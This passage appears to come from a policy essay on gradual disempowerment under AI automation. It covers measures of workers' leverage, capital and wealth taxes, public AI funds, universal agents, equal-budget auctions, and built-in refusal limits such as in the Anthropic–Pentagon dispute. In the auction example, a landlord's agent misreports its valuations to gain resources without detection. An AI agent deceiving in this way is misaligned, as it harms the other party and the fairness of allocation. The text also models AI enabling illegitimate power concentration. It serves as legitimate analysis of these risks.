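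People may also fight back long before they have lost everything. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people react to what they expect, as customers can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. Large conflicts over AI could therefore come before AI has replaced most workers.

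Jedlička's objection makes it unlikely that most people would lose their say without resisting, but it doesn't show who would win. Strikes and mass refusals work best while employers and governments still need people. A movement that waited until wages had vanished would have lost much of its strength, but one that acted on a false alarm could use up public support before it was needed.

Supporting people would cost little in a rich economy. Giving each of the 60 workers her original income of 0.68 would take 41 of the automated society's 1,000 units, or about 4 per cent. The owner could cover this with a tenth of his income. The low cost makes a decent minimum standard of living much more likely if anyone in power cares about the workers at all. But this support doesn't give them a say, because whoever pays can stop paying. Oman's rulers, for example, supplied health care but kept the decisions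 for themselves.

In the comments on Kulveit (2025), *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett doesn't think such a decline must be bad. He points to the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution, a change few people now regret. The comparison fits poorly if AI everywhere is faithful, because workers would then lose power to a smaller part of the population, whereas aristocrats lost it to a much larger one.

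### Signs an assessor could watch

Existing measures mostly compare humans with AI systems, which hides how power is divided among humans. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) defines a "power shift" as the share of all income that goes to AI labour and capital owned by AI systems. If every AI works for a human and owns nothing, people receive everything its labour earns. The measure would still rise as AI did more of the work, but it would have the same value whether one person received those earnings or everyone shared them equally.

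*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) uses the human share of all labour income instead:

P = h/(h + a), with h = w₀e^(−λL)(1 − L) and a = w∞(1 − e^(−λL))L

L is the share of labour that AI does, w₀ is the human wage at the start, w∞ is the level that the AI wage approaches, and λ sets how fast wages change. If w₀ is 1, λ is 3 and AI does 90 per cent of the work, humans' total pay has fallen by more than 99 per cent. With w∞ at 1, P is 0.8 per cent. But the paper predicts that w∞ will approach zero, and with w∞ at 0.001, P is 89 per cent. People would then appear to keep most of their economic power after losing nearly all their pay, only because the AI wage was so low.

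*Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models. It doesn't treat all deference to AI as harmful, since people also sensibly defer to doctors. It also raises the possibility that teams of humans and AI will replace people working alone before AI replaces the teams. If the humans in these teams mostly adopt the AI's judgements, their values could lose influence while they still have jobs. Evidence from conversations can reveal early changes in how people make decisions, but not whether those decisions still affect a government.

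An assessor who wants to know about leverage could watch these signs:

| Sign | What would be worrying | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tax revenue from wages | It falls towards the level of an oil state | Voters may still control the money, as in Norway |
| Share of public functions that staff could halt | Police, courts, tax collection or vote counting could continue if all staff refused | Staff who can stop a service may be unable to restart it without AI |
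| Separate ways to reverse a decision | They all depend on the same company or office | A procedure may exist on paper and fail when somebody tries it |
| Spending on education and health | It falls while the government's revenue rises | AI may have made the same services cheaper |
| Defeats the government accepts | It ignores court rulings or election results | It may stop losing because nobody dares to challenge it |

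Drago and Laine suggest looking at where states get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of average state revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. In Saudi Arabia, oil supplies about 75 per cent. If taxes on AI companies and their largest customers approached that level, governments would have much less reason to care about workers. These companies' share of the economy is a poor substitute for their share of state revenue, because the two can differ widely. By 1900, for example, nitrate and iodine accounted for only 14 per cent of Chile's output but half of its government's revenue.

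Workers' pay could rise every year while their leverage shrank, so rising wages could be falsely reassuring. Autor and Kausik estimate that a technology that lowered labour's share of income would raise pay in all twelve industrialised economies they studied. They also warn that the fall in labour's share could threaten the stability of democratic governments if workers own little of the capital.

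To check whether people could reverse a decision, the assessor should list everyone whose cooperation each method of reversal needs. Suppose citizens could undo an unlawful order through the courts, parliament or officials who refuse to carry it out. If all three rely on one company's AI, that company can block them all, and so can anyone who controls it. Safeguards are weaker when a smaller group can block all of them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats this check as a search for any group that could disable every route to recovery.

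Nobody has established how far any of these figures can move before people lose their say for good. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats a call by Kulveit and colleagues for research on such thresholds, and on how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that replaces their influence. Until reliable thresholds exist, an assessor can test some of the safeguards directly. For instance, a tax office could run for a day without its AI, or a court could order a ministry to reverse an automated decision and time the reversal.

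## Choosing corrections and testing whether they hold

A remedy for one problem can be useless against another. A free public agent could help the tenant bargain with her landlord, but it couldn't find work for a bookkeeper whose clients have all replaced her with AI. A monthly payment would support the bookkeeper without giving her any say over whether it continued. An assessor should therefore look for a remedy that acts on the cause of the failure she found. She then needs to know what the remedy costs, who has to agree to it and how it could fail.

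### Taxing the returns on capital

Wealth concentrates in the example society because the owner's fortune grows by 9 per cent a year and the savers' by 4.8 per cent. A tax on the owner's returns can close the gap. He saves 90 per cent of a 10 per cent return, so the tax rate T has to satisfy

0.9 × 10% × (1 − T) = 4.8%

which gives a rate of about 47 per cent, or 4.7 per cent of his wealth each year. The table shows each group's share of wealth after 50 years, starting from a total of 100.

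| | Owner | Savers | Workers | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 85.5% | 14.4% | 0.1% | 4,212 |
| Tax, and the government spends the revenue | 41.9% | 57.6% | 0.5% | 1,052 |
| Tax, and workers get the revenue as shares | 30.6% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 1,442 |

The tax alone stops the owner from getting further ahead of the savers. But the workers' share still falls from 5 per cent to half a per cent, because they save nothing while the other two groups keep getting richer. In the last row, the workers keep the shares they receive and spend only what those shares earn.

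The government could also pay out the revenue as income. After tenfold growth, the tax would raise 187 units a year from the owner, or 3.1 for each worker, more than four times a worker's original income. Workers would own no more capital than before, though, and the payments would stop when the tax did.

The tax rate has to rise with wealth. If everyone paid 47 per cent, the owner's fortune would grow by 4.8 per cent a year and the savers' by 2.6 per cent, so the ratio of his wealth to theirs would still double every 31 years. Trammell and Patel find the same weakness in a flat consumption tax whose revenue the government pays back in equal amounts. When output grows in proportion to capital, the tax causes no inefficiency, but capital still ends up completely concentrated.

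The main drawback is slower growth. Total wealth in the second row is a quarter of what it would have been, because the owner would have reinvested most of the money. Trammell and Patel expect capital taxes to do more damage after automation than they do now, since growth will then depend on how much people save. They would accept slower growth because they see a global, steeply progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They also think automation weakens a familiar objection to high taxes, because society will no longer need to reward people for working hard.

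### Why the tax would have to be global

Investors can escape a national tax by building elsewhere, and Trammell and Patel give three reasons why automation would make this easier. First, capital would grow and wear out faster. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put everything they earn into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as its neighbour after about a decade if the return were 5 per cent, and within a year if it were 100 per cent. Second, robot factories wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, so they could go almost anywhere. Third, they might even run in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

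Countries can punish tax havens today because the havens have small economies. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America if they failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. After automation, a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the others combined and become too strong to punish. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor each other and commit to penalties, but they call this hope tenuous.

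Mowshowitz thinks a worldwide tax would be quite feasible if the major powers wanted one, because they can control capital movements and force weaker countries to comply. He doubts they would want one once voters no longer mattered economically or militarily.

### When the tax falls on workers

Albrecht argues that even a global tax could hurt workers, because people can escape it by saving less. Suppose the example society taxes capital income at 40 per cent before automation, and people will hold capital only if it pays them 3 per cent after tax. Capital then has to earn 5 per cent before tax, so people stop replacing capital as it wears out until it is scarce enough to earn that much.

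If σ is 1 and we ignore depreciation, the society ends up with 46 per cent of its original capital. Wages fall from 65 units to 49, and the tax raises 11 units. Even if the government gave all the revenue to wage earners, they would have 60 units, five fewer than before the tax. Albrecht adds that the features Trammell and Patel rely on to predict extreme inequality, such as factories that multiply easily and can go anywhere, are the same ones that let capital escape a tax.

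His objection applies only while there are wages to lose. Once all income comes from capital, a tax can slow growth but can't push wages any lower. A heavy tax could therefore harm workers early in the transition and help them later, when they may no longer have the power to introduce it. A legislature could address this by passing the law early and letting the rate rise automatically as labour's share of income falls.

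### Taxes on land, inheritances and saving

Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. But a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5 per cent of income. In the automated example society, that is at most 50 units a year. This would cover the 41 units needed to give every worker her original income, so the tax could secure the floor. It would do little to change shares, and it wouldn't stop the owner's other capital from compounding.

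Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting with a grant to every newborn. Around half of inherited wealth is money people would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than other capital taxes do. Mowshowitz objects that the very rich may stop dying, and that an inheritance tax high enough to matter would badly distort people's choices.

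Another option is to make rich people spend a minimum amount, as US law does with foundations. The owner would have to spend 5.2 per cent of his wealth each year for it to grow no faster than the savers'. Mowshowitz points out that "spending" is hard to define, and he expects enormous waste as people use up resources to comply. The rule also helps workers only if the owner buys something from them.

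Governments could instead raise small investors' returns, for example by letting banks invest deposits more freely or by taxing private companies more heavily so that more of them sell shares to the public. This would help the savers but do little for the workers, who have almost nothing to invest.

### California's vote on a wealth tax

In November 2026, while most people still had wages and leverage, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Its main backer, a union of healthcare workers, said it would raise $100 billion for health care and education. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one.

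The tax would have done little about compounding even if it had passed. A one-off 5 per cent levy on the owner in the example society would set him back about 15 months relative to the savers.

Proposition 42, which passed narrowly on the same ballot, may matter more. It bans new taxes on business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets, and billionaires provided most of the $159 million behind it, as Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) reported in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections for their wealth*. It is the more durable rule, and it favors the people who would have paid the tax. Only another ballot measure, not the state legislature, can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

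Money wasn't the only reason for the result. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, arguing that a one-time payment wouldn't fix the state's finances. Mowshowitz, who expects a very small tax to be enough to support everyone after automation, had warned that a wealth tax in California now would drive out its technology industry. Voters did support other taxes on the rich. Californians extended a higher rate on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million. But income taxes generally don't apply to gains in the value of shares until the owner sells them, and those gains concentrate wealth.

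### Public funds

A public fund that owns capital on everyone's behalf can pay each person a dividend. This would directly help the workers, who own too little to live on once wages stop. The size of the fund needed depends on how much output has grown by then. If output has only doubled when wages disappear, the workers need 20 per cent of all capital income to reach their original incomes. They own 5 per cent themselves, so the fund has to supply the other 15 per cent. If output has grown tenfold, their own 5 per cent is enough.

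Waiting doesn't necessarily shrink the fund. Suppose it takes a fifth of the owner's wealth and then grows at the same rate as the rest of his wealth. If it starts now, it takes 8 units and grows to 720 after 50 years. If it starts in 25 years, it takes 76 units from his larger fortune and still reaches 720 by year 50.

The case for starting before automation rests on other differences. People can buy shares out of their wages only while they still have wages. A government that buys shares will get more for its money before investors expect automation and bid up the price. Above all, a government has more reason to agree while it still needs its workers.

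The largest American proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders released in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million (Roll Call, 2026). Sanders estimates that the fund holding these shares would be worth nearly $7 trillion, or about $20,000 for each American (Newsday, 2026). At a 5 per cent return, it could pay everyone roughly $1,000 a year, which matches the dividend reported in *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* (Tom's Hardware). The bill would also tax shares that companies issue later, including those they give to employees, so companies couldn't dilute the public's half by issuing more (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*).

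President Trump has also supported some public ownership. According to Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), the government already holds stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for extending this to AI companies. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, much less than the 50% Sanders wants (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). In one survey, 69% of Americans supported moving half of big AI companies' stock into a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). In October, Cameron (2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*) still described such a fund as an idea in circulation.

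A fund that owns only AI companies may miss most of the gains, which could go to those companies' customers and to the owners of robots, land and other firms. A government that owns half of an industry also loses money whenever it restrains that industry. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public investment partly as insurance against regulation.

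Control of the fund is another risk. Under the Sanders bill, the president would nominate its seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office says the public must be able to slow AI down, and a large voting stake could make that possible. But a president with a friendly Senate might eventually choose all seven commissioners, who would vote half the shares in every leading AI company. That could weaken people's say even if the fund repaired the floor.

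### Grants of shares or computing power

Giving shares to individuals would leave no central body for a president to capture. But people can sell their shares, and a family that does so after wages disappear may never recover. Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. This would protect a worker's children from her mistakes but take away some of her freedom.

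Governments could instead grant computing power, which people could use to run their own agents or rent out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year. At that rate, a one-time grant of chips would be worth 17 per cent of its original value after five years. A permanent right to a share of the country's computing capacity would last longer, because somebody would have to keep replacing the hardware. Sharp and colleagues warn that forced redistribution of computing power could take resources away from large projects that benefit everyone.

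### Public agents and matched opponents

The simplest remedy for the agent gap is to give everyone a decent agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss *universal basic agency*, the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to help them pursue whatever goals they have. A government could run this agent itself or subsidize private ones. A single public provider might discourage competition and leave everyone dependent on it. Subsidies avoid this problem, but the private agents may serve their providers' commercial interests.

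The agent also needs permission to act. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison and colleagues describe how online platforms block users' agents, often secretly. They also describe how an American court, in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, has been moving towards requiring the platform's permission as well as the user's. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. The agent would identify itself and the person it represents, and the platform could restrict it only to prevent a concrete harm, using the least restrictive means available.

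A baseline agent may still lose to a better one, as GPT-5-mini did to GPT-5.2, so a marketplace could make the agents equally capable by upgrading the weaker one or limiting the stronger one. Upgrading costs more to run, but limiting can lose some of the gains from trade, since weak agents miss more of them.

Matching is also easy to evade. A landlord could have a stronger system plan the negotiation in private and then give the plan to the agent he is allowed to use. An agent's overall ability may be a poor predictor of how well it bargains, so the marketplace would have to test agents on the kind of deal they will negotiate.

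### An auction with equal budgets

Even equally good agents will get different results if one has more money to spend. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose giving each person's agent the same amount of a special currency and auctioning shared resources, such as computing power, private datasets and priority for urgent tasks. They build on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *envy test*, under which a division is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

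Suppose a city has 100 hours of fast computing and 50 searches of a rent database to divide between the tenant and the landlord. The tenant values a search as much as four hours of computing, and the landlord values it as much as one hour. If each gets 100 credits, everything sells when an hour costs 1 credit and a search costs 2. The tenant buys all the searches and the landlord buys all the hours. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the same resources, with value measured in hours of computing.

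| | Tenant gets | Worth to her | Landlord gets | Worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no auction | 50 hours, 25 searches | 150 | 50 hours, 25 searches | 75 |
| 100 credits each | 50 searches | 200 | 100 hours | 100 |
| Tenant has 100 credits, landlord 900 | 15 searches | 60 | 100 hours, 35 searches | 135 |
| 100 credits each, landlord's agent exaggerates | 41.7 searches | 167 | 100 hours, 8.3 searches | 108 |

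When the tenant and landlord have equal budgets, both do a third better than under an equal split, and neither would want to swap purchases. When the landlord has nine times as many credits, the result fails the envy test because the tenant would much rather have the landlord's purchases.

In the last row, the landlord's agent falsely reports that a search is worth three hours to him. This raises the price of searches and lowers the price of hours, so he can afford all the hours and a few searches. The tenant loses a sixth of her searches but still wouldn't swap her share for his, so the envy test doesn't detect the false report. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively or make better use of what they buy. People with equal budgets therefore still need good agents.

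The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one. If people could freely buy credits with ordinary money, the landlord would soon have his 900 again, so the organiser would have to restrict such purchases. The auction can divide only what its organiser controls. A public computing fund could already hold one, but the owner of a private data centre would have to agree or be made to contribute.

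### Limits on what an AI will do for its principal

The remedies so far leave every AI system faithful. Another approach gives up some faithfulness to protect other people, as the hard rules in OpenAI's Model Spec do. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude instructs the model not to help any group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic also says in the document that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

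Such limits work best when everyone's AI has them. In the advertising example, both firms would gain if both agents refused to run campaigns, but if only one firm's agent refused, that firm would lose. A developer that adds a limit on its own may therefore put its customers at a disadvantage, and some will leave for a developer that hasn't.

Limits could also replace some of the protection that society loses when AI systems take over from officials. In the earlier example, the chance that everyone complied with an illegal order rose from 8 to 77 per cent when obedient AI systems replaced 45 of the 50 officials. If the AI systems refused such orders nine times out of ten, the chance would fall back to 8 per cent. But copies of one model tend to make the same decision, and whoever can retrain that model can remove all 45 refusals at once, whereas a leader would have had to replace the officials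 one by one.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep two limits on how the US government, one of the most powerful principals in the world, could use Claude. It sought assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

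Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

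The case shows that a developer can refuse a powerful customer, but that refusing can be costly. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from looking for another supplier. Suppose three companies have equally good AI and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of insisting on the same limit. The chance that all three do is only 51 per cent.

The appeals court's reasoning makes this kind of protection harder to maintain. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But a developer can't build a limit into a model without influencing how it behaves. If governments exclude suppliers for having that influence, companies that sell to them will have an incentive to give it up.

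The government's argument also has some force. Citizens who worry about military surveillance may be glad that Anthropic objected, but they didn't elect the company and can't vote it out if it sets different limits. A law that set the same limits for every supplier and agency would address both this lack of accountability and the problem of switching suppliers, but the government would have to agree to restrict its own power.

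### Rerunning the tests and asking who could repeal the remedy

After choosing a remedy, the assessor should rerun all five tests, including those the society passed before, since a remedy can repair one and damage another. Take the 47 per cent tax, with the revenue paid to the workers after tenfold growth:

- **Floor:** Each worker receives 3.9 units, well above her original 0.68.
- **Shares:** The owner's income falls from 480 times a worker's to 54 times. The workers together receive 24 per cent of all income, compared with 41 per cent before automation.
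- **Say:** The workers keep their votes, but they now depend on the government for most of their income, and the government depends on the owner for much of its revenue.
- **Efficiency:** Saving falls and growth slows. The tax fails this test if another one could pay the workers as much and leave the owner better off too.
- **Long-run value:** More people can put resources into what they think worthwhile, but there will be fewer resources in total.

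She should then ask who could repeal the remedy and what people would have left if they did.

| Remedy | Who could undo it | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tax that pays people an income | The legislature, or a large country that leaves the agreement | Whatever they had saved |
| Public fund | The legislature, or whoever appoints the managers | Past dividends |
| Shares for individuals | A government willing to seize them, or holders who sell | The shares they still hold |
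| Public agent | Whoever pays for it, or platforms that block it | Deals it has already made |
| Auction with equal budgets | The organiser, by selling extra credits | Resources they have bought |
| Built-in limits | The developer, or a government that puts pressure on it | Nothing |

Suppose the example society taxes the owner for 25 years and then stops. If the workers received the revenue as income and spent it, they would be back to living on their original 5 units of wealth. If they received it as shares and kept them, they would still own 95 units after the tax ended.

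A remedy is also likely to last longer if separate bodies must approve its repeal. A remedy with a 3 per cent chance of repeal each year has only a 22 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If repeal required two independent bodies to vote for it in the same year, and each had a 3 per cent chance of doing so, the remedy would have a 96 per cent chance of lasting that long. That chance would fall back towards 22 per cent if one party controlled both bodies or one company's AI advised both. Requiring both votes would also protect a bad rule, so the assessor should make a remedy hard to repeal only when she is confident that it works.

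Formal obstacles may not hold if nobody who wants to keep the remedy has any power. Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production might keep a say because they could do damage. A commenter who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines. If such weapons did threaten the state, it would have a reason to control its population more tightly.

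A remedy is safer when influential people have a stake in it. In the example society, the 39 savers own more than half of the capital at the start. If the public fund pays only the workers, the savers lose nothing if the owner gets it abolished. Paying everyone gives the savers a reason to defend the fund, so the owner has to overcome their opposition as well, but the same fund then pays each worker 40 per cent less.
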